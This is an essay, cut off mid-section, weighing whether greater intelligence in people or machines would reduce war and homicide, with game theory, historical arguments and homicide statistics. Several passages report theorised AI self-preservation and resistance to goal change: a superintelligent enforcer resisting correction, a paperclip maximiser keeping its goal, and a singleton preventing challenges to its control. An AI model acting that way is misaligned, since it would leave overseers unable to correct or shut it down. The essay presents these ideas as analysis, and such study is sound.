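# Whether superhuman intelligence could reduce human violence

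## What does it mean to say that greater intelligence would reduce violence?

Violence is deliberate physical harm that people do to one another, from assault and homicide to war. Some transhumanists (people who want to use technology to extend human abilities) and some writers on the "singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, think that minds better than ours could end the worst of it. They believe ordinary people will eventually turn some dispute into killing on an enormous scale, perhaps with nuclear weapons or an engineered disease. Enhanced humans might prevent that, and so might a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task and is usually imagined as a machine. Critics reply that wars come from incentives and weak institutions, and that smarter people or machines would face the same incentives.

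### Two claims

The view combines two claims that people often confuse. The necessity claim is that unenhanced humans cannot avoid mass-casualty conflict indefinitely. The sufficiency claim is that greater intelligence, in people or machines, would greatly reduce such conflict. Unenhanced humans are people whose mental abilities have not been raised by drugs, implants, genetic selection or similar technology. Mass-casualty conflict here means an attack, by an organised group or a single person, that kills people on a very large scale.

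The necessity claim and the sufficiency claim could each be true without the other. Suppose people are bound to destroy themselves because rival armed groups cannot trust each other. Smarter groups might destroy themselves too, perhaps sooner, with better weapons. The necessity claim would then be true and the sufficiency claim false. Or suppose a superhuman mediator would settle nearly every dangerous quarrel, but ordinary people could do the same by patiently extending courts, treaties and inspections. Greater intelligence would then be sufficient but unnecessary.

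The necessity claim is about the very long run, because it includes the word "indefinitely", so a peaceful century would not refute it. The claim also does not imply that intelligence is the remedy. If the fault lies in people's tempers or loyalties, they may need different motives (moral enhancement) rather than more intelligence. The sufficiency claim is a forecast of what would happen if minds improved, and its plausibility depends a good deal on what "violence" and "intelligence" mean.

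### Which violence, and which intelligence

A quicker grasp of consequences, or more self-control, might prevent some impulsive violence. A man who hits a stranger in a bar, for example, usually gains nothing and may regret it within a minute. Planned violence is different because poisoners, armed robbers and terrorists have already thought about consequences. More intelligence might show them a better way than violence to get what they want, but it might equally help them plan the violence better. If the plan is an engineered pandemic, one capable person could do as much harm as once required an army.

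War between organised groups differs again, because most of the people who fight have no personal quarrel with one another, and the few leaders who decide to fight may be calm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines conflict as a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, and distinguishes it from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal still fail. On that definition, conflict depends as much on the relationship between the parties as on the psychology of either one. Evidence that more intelligent people get into fewer fights would therefore not by itself show anything about war.

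"Intelligence" is at least as ambiguous. It can mean cognitive ability, or how well a person reasons, remembers and learns, which IQ tests try to measure. It can mean good judgement, which includes weighing evidence fairly and noticing when one is fooling oneself. In casual use it often includes good aims, as when people call a cruel policy stupid even though it achieved what its designers wanted. If a staff officer is planning an invasion, high cognitive ability will improve the plan. Good judgement may reveal whether the plan would work, but only good aims would make the officer unwilling to carry out one that would.

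Writers on AI mostly use "intelligence" in a sense that leaves aims out. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses it to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". To show how much this excludes, Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and Bostrom would count him as intelligent.

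### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom goes on from this definition to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence helps with instrumental goals, which the agent pursues as a means to a final goal. The term "orthogonal" comes from geometry, where it describes axes at right angles, and a position on one axis doesn't determine the position on the other.

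In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong instead defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong's best argument is that anyone who denies this must believe there is some goal that no efficient machine could pursue, even if a whole society spent a million years and vast resources trying to build one. That belief looks untenable when the goal is conquest.

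If the thesis is right, the sufficiency claim has a gap, because greater skill at reaching goals would help aggressors as well as peacemakers. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe the opposite assumption, that a more capable system will also be more moral, as common and mostly unspoken. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it cannot refute the sufficiency claim, which is about what would probably happen. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* fairly criticizes the slide from "a clever mind could have terrible aims" to "it probably would". Defenders of the sufficiency claim still need a reason to expect good results, and there seem to be two possibilities. Either intelligence tends to bring good aims with it, or clever minds would keep the peace even with selfish aims.

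In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) observe that humans can think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize that this is a poor way to spend a life. A superintelligence, which by definition surpasses us in nearly every domain, should be able to do the same. They conclude that the orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching given goals, but doubtful for general intelligence of the human kind.

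In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that a machine able to revise its goal may have no motive to do so. A machine that wants only paperclips (Bostrom's stock example) might write excellent ethics papers, but it would have a reason not to change its goal, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Dung also considers the argument that a superintelligence would have some motivation to act well if moral truths exist, if it could know them, and if nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without feeling some motivation to do it. The last premise is called internalism, and about 41 per cent of the specialists in a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted or leaned towards it. Dung answers that internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would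 say that it had not really made the judgement, but that would not make the machine any less dangerous.

That reply seems more convincing for machines than for people. Dung allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI but linked in humans, who regularly rethink what they want.

In a newer objection, Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict text from billions of human documents. No mind can examine every consequence of every action. Even in chess, about thirty possible moves at each of sixty turns make some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. A mind therefore has to filter for relevance before it reasons, and it uses its values to do this. Language models learn their filter from human writing, so they acquire human values along with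 human knowledge. If asked to maximise paperclip production, such a model would not suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

This is a fairly good reason to expect a text predictor to behave decently most of the time, but it carries less weight on the subject of war. Human writing condemns murder but also contains many respectable arguments for particular wars, and a model that learns from it will absorb both. Heylighen also holds that a language model takes its goals from the user's prompt. If so, two hostile governments could each use one to pursue their own goals. And as Dung notes, developers further train commercial models by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that somebody else has specified. In principle, that reward could be almost anything.

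Even a truly benevolent superintelligence might not be good for humans. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the transhumanist philosopher Pearce (2019) finds it unclear why such a superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" like present-day humans to exist.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The second way to close the gap is for enemies to keep their aims but pursue them without fighting. War destroys things, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer, and clever enemies might be expected to find it. The simplest reason to doubt that they would is the prisoner's dilemma, a game named after a story about two arrested robbers, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does. An arms treaty can create the same problem. Two states have agreed to limit their weapons, and each must decide whether to keep to the limit without knowing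 what the other will do. In each cell, the first number is the value of the outcome to State A and the second is its value to State B.

| | State B keeps the limit | State B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Breaking is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both break the treaty and get 1 each, although neither has made a mistake and both could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this conclusion, so a cleverer state would merely reach it faster. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives arms races and pre-emptive wars as examples of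 the wider problem, since nations may prefer peace and still arm or strike because they fear a neighbour.

If the game is repeated and nobody knows which round will be the last, even a purely selfish state can do better by keeping the limit. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability *p*, which game theorists call the "shadow of the future". Suppose also that each state keeps the limit until the other breaks it, then breaks it in every later round. Always keeping the limit is worth 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + …, or 3/(1 − *p*). Breaking it now is worth 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one half, and keeping the limit is worth more when *p* is higher.

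Playing this way takes very little intellect. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) based a model of reciprocity on the repeated game and meant it to cover bacteria as well as primates. The players need to be likely to meet again and to have some way of noticing a breach. Even then, peace is not guaranteed, because if two states always break the limit, each is also making its best reply to the other.

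When players know which round is the last, sharper reasoning can do harm. Both will defect in the final round because they can't be punished afterward. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The argument requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, and sure that the other is sure. If players even slightly suspect that their opponent might reciprocate, cooperation can become reasonable again for most of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the oddity that cooperation in such models comes from gaps in the players' knowledge or ability rather than from an extra capacity.

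Nuclear deterrence is an attempt to alter the payoffs. Each side keeps enough weapons safe from attack, for instance on submarines, to destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. If both sides believe this, even bitter enemies do better to hold back, because striking first would bring ruin. Deterrence can work without goodwill, but it requires reliable warning systems, leaders who read them correctly, and a threat that the other side believes, even though carrying it out after an attack would save nobody. Unlike punishment in the repeated game, which means another bad round, nuclear retaliation may end the game altogether. Greater intelligence could reduce the risk of war by helping people recognize false alarms, but it could also make submarines easier to find, which would bring back the temptation to strike first.

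### Three routes

People who accept the sufficiency claim have proposed three ways to use greater intelligence, and each would change a different part of the treaty game.

One possibility is to enhance people with drugs, genetic selection or brain implants. If the numbers in the table represent what the players want, making the players more intelligent doesn't change them, but it could still help. People who see further ahead may give later rounds more weight, which has the same effect as raising *p*, and people with better judgement may be less likely to imagine a breach that never happened. Enhanced people would also keep their existing aims, good and bad.

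Another possibility is to leave people as they are and give them superhuman advisers or mediators. Talk alone does not change the payoffs either, but a trusted mediator might verify that both sides are keeping the limit, or find a bargain that neither had thought of. If each government has its own adviser, however, each might simply get better at strategy. Hammond and colleagues stress that AI systems which faithfully serve different people will not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge.

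The last route is to let a superintelligence enforce peace. It would be a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to its control. In the treaty game, it could fine whoever breaks the limit, and any fine above 2 would make keeping the limit the better choice. With a fine of 3, a player whose partner keeps the limit gets 2 for breaking it and 3 for keeping it. If the partner breaks the limit, the player gets −2 for breaking it and 0 for keeping it. Selfish players would then cooperate, but only as long as the fines continued. However, the fines don't have to come from a superior mind. Baumann cites the police and the courts as institutions that already make peaceful coexistence advantageous in this way. The case for a superintelligent enforcer therefore rests on conflicts that no ordinary police force can control, above all those between nuclear-armed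 states.

One route to greater intelligence may speed up another. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, mentions that brain implants could lead to superintelligent machines sooner by making people better at the hard problems of building them.

The orthogonality thesis matters most for the enforcer, because its aims would decide the outcome. People could ignore an adviser with bad aims, at least for a time, and enhanced people with bad aims would face other enhanced people. Bostrom also argues that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and to stop others from changing that goal, since it will achieve less of what it now wants if it is gone or wants something else. An enforcer with slightly wrong aims would therefore have reason to resist correction, and nobody could force it to accept.

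## Who argued that people need greater intelligence to avoid mass killing, and how does the argument run?

The worry that people are not clever enough to survive their own weapons is older than the atomic bomb. In the preface to *Back to Methuselah* (1921), George Bernard Shaw wrote that over forty years as a socialist campaigner he had increasingly doubted "whether the human animal, as he exists at present," could solve the social problems that civilisation creates, and that the First World War had confirmed his doubt.

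Shaw's explanation was that schools teach the technical side of war honestly and well but teach politics badly, because a teacher who told the truth about politics would soon have no pupils. A generous boy therefore learns to fly, drop bombs and handle a machine-gun without any political understanding. Weapons had also become cheap. Shaw thought that because submarines, bombs and poison gas were now easy to make, the British government feared Ireland more than it had feared the German Empire.

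Shaw thought better motives would not be enough, because "good intentions do not carry with them a grain of political science". His friends Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the ablest students of that science he knew, had needed forty years to work out a scheme that met the needs of the time, and he saw little hope that a tired voter could follow them. So he wanted people to live for three hundred years or more, long enough to grow up, and he believed they could do this by wanting it badly enough. Biologists have since abandoned the theory of evolution behind this remedy, but his account of the problem has held up better. Shaw also thought that earlier civilisations had collapsed in the same way, which suggests a recurring disaster rather than a final one.

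### Clever dolphins and a badly wired brain

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade the American government to build the atomic bomb, added a superior mind to the argument in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961). The story is a mock history in which the world escapes nuclear war several times, more by luck than wisdom. American and Soviet biologists at a joint institute in Vienna learn to talk to dolphins, which prove far more intelligent than humans and earn the institute five Nobel Prizes. The institute then buys television stations and broadcasts a programme that explains the possible solutions to each political problem and the drawbacks of each solution.

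Disarmament eventually follows, but the steps towards it do not require superhuman intelligence. A common fund compensates countries for what they lose by imposing sanctions. Russia offers Poland strips of land in the east if Poland gives Germany similar strips in the west, and Poland agrees once it gets money for the families who must move. The German nationalist party then splits, because even its supporters will not fight for what they can get peacefully. Once disarmament is well advanced, a virus kills the dolphins and a fire destroys nearly all the records. A rival institute in Munich apparently fails to find any dolphin language.

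Szilard lets the reader suspect that the scientists had thought of everything themselves. Europhysics News (1998) quotes him as saying that the book was about "the stupidity of man" and not the intelligence of the dolphin. On that reading, the story counts against the claim that people need greater intelligence, since human ideas end the arms race. It works better as an argument for a trusted mediator, because the dolphins' real contribution is that both sides trust them.

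The novelist and essayist Arthur Koestler blamed human violence on poor communication between the neocortex, the newer part of the brain that reasons, and the older parts that govern emotion. According to the Kirkus Reviews notice of his book *Janus*, he gave our species a low life expectancy because of the "paranoid streak" revealed by its past record. He saw our capacity for "self-transcendence", rather than selfishness, as the main danger. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, he writes that this capacity can turn us into artists, saints or killers, "but more likely into killers".

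Time's *Request for Survival* describes Koestler's remedy as a drug that would reconcile the conflicting parts of the brain. That is closer to moral enhancement, which the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu later advocated at length, than to raising intelligence. If the problem is that the intellect does not control behavior, more intelligent people might just find better reasons for violence.

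The political theorist Bernard Crick (1982) listed three objections: the species has survived and flourished despite its supposed defect, nobody can plot a "growth curve" for ethics, and Koestler's account of the brain was "virtually untenable" as a guide to policy. The last two seem right. The first is weaker than it sounds, because for nearly all of human history nobody had a weapon that could kill a large part of the species.

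### Ultraintelligent machines and posthumans

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Later writers call such a machine a superintelligence. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

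Good's opening sentence claims that greater intelligence is necessary, and the word "early" adds a deadline. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, explains that Good thought people faced so many tangled problems, including war and the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could save them. Barrat connects this view with the wartime code-breaking, in which machines had helped to defeat Germany. The comparison fits a theory of peace poorly, because those machines helped one side win a war that had already begun.

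Good expected the machines to create social problems as well as solve them. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. His former assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) adopts Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but draws a darker conclusion. Vinge thought that superhuman minds would come if they were possible, because a country that banned them would only leave others to build them, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. He also favoured linking people and computers more closely, but warned that software that makes a team work better would, in a political setting, "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

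The phrase "intelligence increase" comes from Timothy Leary, the psychologist best known for promoting LSD. He coined the slogan SMI²LE, which according to The Outline stood for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension and first appeared in a 1974 book. In *Neuropolitics*, Leary describes conflicts such as the Cold War as "genetically useful" because they push the great powers into technological competition and so speed up the evolution of the nervous system. He valued conflict as a route to intelligence, which is nearly the reverse of arguing that people need greater intelligence to avoid mass killing.

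The writer Robert Anton Wilson, who borrowed heavily from Leary, more or less makes the sufficiency claim. In *Human Intelligence Increase*, Wilson (1980) predicted that poor people would find more rational ways than terrorism to demand their share. He thought that moving into space would end the long fight over one planet's resources, and that people could outgrow their irrationality. However, his definition of "intelligence" includes emotional understanding and the ability to deal with others without exploiting them, so it already contains much of the peacefulness he predicted.

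Wilson rejected the claim that people need greater intelligence to avoid mass killing. He wrote that there was "no need to build doomsday scenarios" because every problem has a solution. But in the same article he said that a dictator might clone an army of killers, and he thought people could accept cloning only if they believed that intelligence was going to rise too.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". That includes his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* and the "Sysop Scenario", his early idea of a superintelligence that would keep people from harming one another. Émile Torres, in the hostile account *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), reports that Yudkowsky first expected the singularity in 2021 and also predicted that nanotechnology, engineering at the scale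 of molecules, would kill everyone by 2010. Anyone who believed both forecasts had a strong reason to try to bring about the singularity sooner, since it would otherwise come eleven years too late.

Yudkowsky later became less hopeful that greater intelligence alone would bring peace. Like Bostrom, he expects that a mind able to rewrite itself would keep its original motives, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. The future may therefore depend on the goals of the first such mind.

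Anissimov and Mijic also made the hopeful case in a magazine series that began in November 2009. They listed war, disease, ageing and poverty among the problems that "genuinely smarter beings could solve". They conceded that such beings might not solve everything, but bet that they would do much better than humans. They also pointed out that human intelligence had invented nuclear weapons and wiped out millions of other species, which is a discouraging precedent for humans living alongside smarter beings.

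### Walker's case

The philosopher Mark Walker made the most complete version of the argument in a 2009 essay, whose central passage is quoted at length in First Things, a religious magazine. Walker argues that we should create "posthumans", who would be smarter, happier, longer-lived and more virtuous than we are. He grants that this may be a very dangerous experiment, but he thinks not trying is more dangerous, because advancing technology makes it highly probable that "a human-only future will end in extinction".

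The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, describes the choice as Walker sees it. If nothing changes, more and more people will be able to do enormous harm, especially with biotechnology. Giving up the dangerous knowledge would take draconian measures that hardly seem plausible. The remaining option is to create posthumans, who according to Walker "probably won't have much more capacity for evil than we have", since we can already destroy civilisation or soon will be able to. But they might be much better at avoiding it.

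Walker's posthumans would be both smarter and more virtuous, so his argument is only partly about intelligence. If virtue alone accounted for the reduction in violence, the argument would support moral enhancement but not the claim that greater intelligence is enough to reduce violence.

### The argument in numbered steps

Shaw, Good and Walker all doubted that people as they are could cope for long, but none of them made the strongest version of the claim, that human beings cannot settle their disputes without bloodshed. That version and the chain of premises below are reconstructions, although each premise comes from a particular writer.

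1. Weapons that can kill very large numbers of people grow more destructive and easier to get.
2. Human judgement does not improve as fast.
3. Some yearly risk of catastrophe therefore persists, and a risk that persists will sooner or later be realised.
4. Greater intelligence, in people or in machines, would lower that risk a great deal.

Premises 1 to 3 together make up the necessity claim, and premise 4 is the sufficiency claim. Shaw supplied premises 1 and 2. Szilard's lucky escapes illustrate premise 3, and Good and Walker relied on something like premise 4.

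Even if all four premises are true, it does not quite follow that people should seek greater intelligence. The argument also needs the premise that nothing safer would lower the risk as much. Walker tried to supply it when he dismissed giving up the technology as implausible. But there are options between a global ban on biology and creating a new species, including inspections, treaties and safer laboratories.

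### What the arithmetic does and does not prove

The third premise rests on a calculation. If the annual hazard, the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, stays constant at *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Even a hazard of 1 per cent leaves only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century without one, because 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.37.

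| Annual hazard | Chance of escaping for 50 years | For 100 years | For 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 22% | 5% | almost none |

If the yearly risk of catastrophe stays fixed at any level above zero, the chance of avoiding one shrinks towards zero as the years pass. Lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lengthens the average wait from a hundred years to a thousand.

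The argument's weak point is its assumption that the yearly hazard is fixed. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 per cent and people cut it by 2 per cent of its current value every year, for example through better warning systems or fewer weapons. The hazards for all future years then add up to only 0.5, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 61 per cent. So catastrophe is not certain even if the risk never reaches zero, provided that the risk falls fast enough.

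The hazard does have to fall fast enough. If it is 1 in 101 in the first year, 1 in 102 in the second, 1 in 103 in the third and so on, it approaches zero, yet the chance of escape is 50 per cent after a hundred years and 10 per cent after nine hundred. That chance keeps falling towards zero because the yearly hazards add up without limit. The necessity claim therefore depends on showing that ordinary people cannot bring the hazard down quickly enough and keep it down. The multiplication cannot show that, so the argument has to rely on premise 2.

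The same arithmetic applies to superintelligences. If a world run by them had a fixed 0.01 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years without one, and that chance would keep shrinking over longer periods. If the standard is avoiding catastrophe indefinitely, intelligence must keep lowering the risk over time.

Good and Walker wrote about human survival and extinction. The yearly risk of extinction must be lower than the risk of a mass-casualty war, since only some such wars would kill everyone. Most of humanity would live through a war that killed a hundred million people, and might take more care afterwards.

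### How large is the hazard of nuclear war?

Nobody can work out the annual risk of nuclear war by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the annual risk had been 3 per cent throughout, the chance of eighty years without nuclear war would have been about 9 per cent, so a risk that high looks doubtful. At 1 per cent the chance would have been 45 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, 92 per cent. The record therefore favours an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one, which is weak evidence.

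A sharper estimate has to take near misses into account, which requires a good deal of personal judgement. Suppose a really dangerous crisis happens every twenty years on average. If one in five such crises would end in nuclear war, the annual risk is 1 per cent, and the chance of getting through a century without nuclear war is 37 per cent. If one in fifty would, the annual risk is 0.1 per cent and the chance is 90 per cent. Both rates are guesses, because historians can study how a particular crisis unfolded but can't rerun it to see how often it would have ended in war.

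The hazard has surely not been constant either. It must have been higher in the worst week of the Cold War than in a calm year, and a new weapon or a new nuclear power could raise it again. A single annual figure just makes the arithmetic easier. The risk seems large enough to worry about, but probably nobody knows it to within a factor of ten.

The risk from engineered diseases is even harder to estimate. Only a state can build a nuclear arsenal, and there are few nuclear states to watch. If Walker is right about biotechnology, the risk depends on how many people could make a lethal virus and would want to, and past wars provide almost no evidence about that.

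### Would smarter leaders hold back?

Transhumanists and their critics debated the fourth premise online in 2009. The optimists cited nuclear deterrence and said a leader would have to be both crazy and stupid to attack an enemy able to strike back. One optimist called this an IQ test that everyone with nuclear weapons had so far passed. By this reasoning, the bombing of Japan did not count as a failure because Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

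The pessimists answered that the leaders may simply have been lucky, and that the first country to develop a new weapon of the same power would face no such test, just as the United States faced none in 1945. The optimists' best reply was that old weapons can deter the users of new ones. A country with a novel plague would still have to fear ordinary missiles, unless the new technology could also stop them. Such deterrence works against governments, but it does little against someone who builds a world-ending device in a basement and does not mind dying. Somebody jokingly proposed settling the matter with an experiment that would give nuclear weapons to a random sample of despots, raise the intelligence of half of them, and have scientists on the moon measure the difference.

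The optimists' point about deterrence is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If every nuclear-armed leader has passed the test, then ordinary minds are good enough to pass it, and the need for better ones is less obvious. A defender has to claim that the leaders passed only narrowly, as in Szilard's story, or that later tests will be harder, as in premise 1.

Others doubted that smarter people would make the world safer. One view was that many of the worst dangers come from fairly intelligent, well-meaning people who invent things, so having more of them would mean more danger. Smarter people would certainly handle today's problems better, but they would also build more complicated organisations and financial contracts and more powerful weapons, and would then need to be smarter again. One contributor mischievously concluded that a lobotomy for everyone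 would improve the species' chances of surviving the century. The logic is less silly than the policy, because if the danger comes from a gap between power and judgement, the first three premises do not establish which of the two to change.

The optimists could answer that more intelligent people are also better at spotting side effects, and that the benefits of intelligence spread beyond the individual. A population that was slightly cleverer on average might govern itself better and cooperate more, even if no single person noticed the change. Whether judgement would then improve faster than invention is an empirical question, but both sides mostly relied on intuition.

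### Why the wisest do not rule

A reviewer in The New Atlantis raised different objections to Walker's essay. To say that wiser and better beings would behave more wisely is close to a tautology, and gives no reason to think the project would succeed in creating them. We also might not recognise posthuman virtue as virtue, just as the reviewer's cat does not understand that it is getting less food than it wants for its own good. And Walker's claim that we have nearly reached the limit of our capacity for evil may show only a lack of imagination, since the neuroscience that might improve people could also make new kinds of pain and degradation possible.

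The reviewer called the whole strategy "doubling down". Walker would presumably reply that doubling down can be right when standing still is worse. Suppose, for example, that creating posthumans carries a one-time 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and, if it goes well, entirely removes the annual risk we already face. If that annual risk is 1 per cent, creating posthumans gives better odds than standing still over any period longer than about ten and a half years. If it is 0.1 per cent, the period has to be more than a century.

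But people could also wait. With a hazard of 1 per cent a year, delaying the gamble by a year is worthwhile if the extra work would cut its risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent, cutting the gamble's risk to 9.9 per cent would be enough. So Walker could be right that people should eventually take the risk, even if Good was wrong to want it taken early.

Walker wanted the brightest and most virtuous to lead civilisation through its dangerous period. A reader who commented on the review raised what may be the most practical objection, asking why the most intelligent, wise and good people do not run the world today, and why they would be any more likely to if technology had created them. People gain power by winning elections, inheriting thrones or staging coups, and wisdom helps only modestly with any of these.

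There are two decent replies. The first is that the wise need not rule if they can advise, as Szilard's dolphins did, though the dolphins had the prestige of five Nobel Prizes and the reach of a chain of television stations. The second is that enhancement might reach nearly everyone, so voters, generals and presidents would all be wiser, whoever gained power. The second reply is stronger, but it changes the proposal from creating a small class of posthuman leaders to enhancing billions of people.

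Even that programme could fall short in Walker's own example of a malevolent amateur with a virus. Suppose ten million people have the skill to make such a virus, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year. The annual hazard is then about 1 per cent. If enhancement made nine in ten of them harmless, the hazard would fall to 0.1 per cent. But if better tools meanwhile enabled ten times as many people to make the virus, with the same share of them enhanced, the hazard would return to 1 per cent.

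## How often do people already settle disputes without killing?

The strongest version of the necessity claim is that people cannot settle their disputes without bloodshed. This is a claim about ordinary quarrels, so anyone can test it by counting how many end in bloodshed. Counting helps much less with the rare disasters that Good and Walker worried about.

### Quarrels that never became wars

*Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (Fearon and Laitin, 1996) observes that peaceful relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence, although journalists and scholars give the opposite impression. The paper compares outbreaks of ethnic violence in Africa in the 1960s and 1970s with the number of neighbouring pairs of groups that could have fought, and finds roughly one outbreak a year for every two thousand pairs.

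Fearon and Laitin credit institutions, many of them informal, with stopping a quarrel between two people from spreading to the rest of their groups. A village may punish its own cattle thief, for example, so that the victim's relatives have no reason to take revenge on the whole village. Its elders need to know who stole the cattle, but they don't need unusual intelligence to do this.

Many of those pairs may have had little to fight about. Territory is a harder test, because disputes over land generally make war more likely, as Vasquez and Henehan (2001) found in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*. Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay, in *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001*, listed 843 cases in which one state officially demanded specific land held by another. They also scored the land's importance by its resources, position and population,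 and by the two states' historical and ethnic ties to it.

| Importance of the land | Claims | Led to a threat, display or use of force | Led to at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85 | 18% | 7% |
| Moderate | 356 | 35% | 19% |
| High | 402 | 53% | 40% |
| All | 843 | 42% | 28% |

So nearly three-quarters of the claims led to no deaths in fighting between the two states. The share that led to full-scale war must be lower than 28 per cent, because the last column includes small border clashes. For 191 claims in the Americas and western Europe, *The ICOW Territorial Claims Data Set* also records 1,004 attempts at peaceful settlement, many of which failed, and only 205 military confrontations.

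Some settlements that look peaceful were decided by force. Of the 736 claims that had ended by 2001, about 34 per cent ended in negotiation between the two states and only 9 per cent in conquest. But many treaties only formalized what an army had already won. When Frederick and colleagues counted those cases as conquests, conquest rose to 25 per cent and negotiation fell to 29. A government may also concede in negotiations because it expects to lose a war.

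Studying only wars can lead to wrong conclusions about what causes them. Suppose that 90 out of 100 wars began under a stubborn leader, and that 810 out of 900 peaceful settlements also involved one. The share is 90 per cent in both groups, so stubbornness made no difference, but someone who looked only at the wars could blame it. Koestler made this mistake when he judged the species by its history of killing and didn't count the peaceful settlements. People with the same brains settled most of their quarrels without killing anyone.

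### The long fall in homicide

Private quarrels have become much less deadly over the centuries. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) reports that royal judges who came to London in 1278 recorded 145 killings from the previous 25 years. Most started as an argument, often after drinking, and two followed a game of chess. If London had about 40,000 inhabitants, its homicide rate was about 15 a year per 100,000 people.

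Eisner collected about 390 estimates of historical homicide rates from more than ninety works and combined them with modern national statistics. The European average was 41 homicides per 100,000 people per year in the fifteenth century, 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. The decline began at different times in different regions.

| Homicides per 100,000 people a year | England | Scandinavia | Italy |
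|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteenth century | 7 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 24 | 32* |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 3 | 12* |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

\* Fewer than five local estimates.

The early numbers are rough, and some historians think they are too rough to use. A famous rate of 110 for medieval Oxford is based on a town of about 6,000 people and only four years, because the historian who calculated it left out two quieter years. A widely used rate of 10 for Sussex in the late sixteenth century assumes 28,000 inhabitants, but later research put the population at about 103,000, which lowers the rate to 3.

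Eisner answers that such errors matter less when the fall is tenfold or more. Some also make the fall look smaller than it was. Early courts tried only a fraction of killers, so their records probably understate medieval violence. Better medicine must explain part of the most recent decline, but surgeons could do little for a stabbed man before the late nineteenth century. Even sharp critics of the long series accept that killing became rarer in several well-documented places, such as Stockholm and Amsterdam, during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and that shorter decline is enough for the present argument.

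### Courts and customs, or different brains?

Scandinavia's homicide rate fell from 24 to 3 in about a hundred years, or four generations, which is hardly enough time for evolution to explain the drop. Peter Frost and Henry Harpending proposed in 2015 that western Europeans had evolved to be less violent because courts executed violent men. They estimated that courts executed 0.5 to 1 per cent of men in each generation and that perhaps as many again died at the scene of the crime or in prison.

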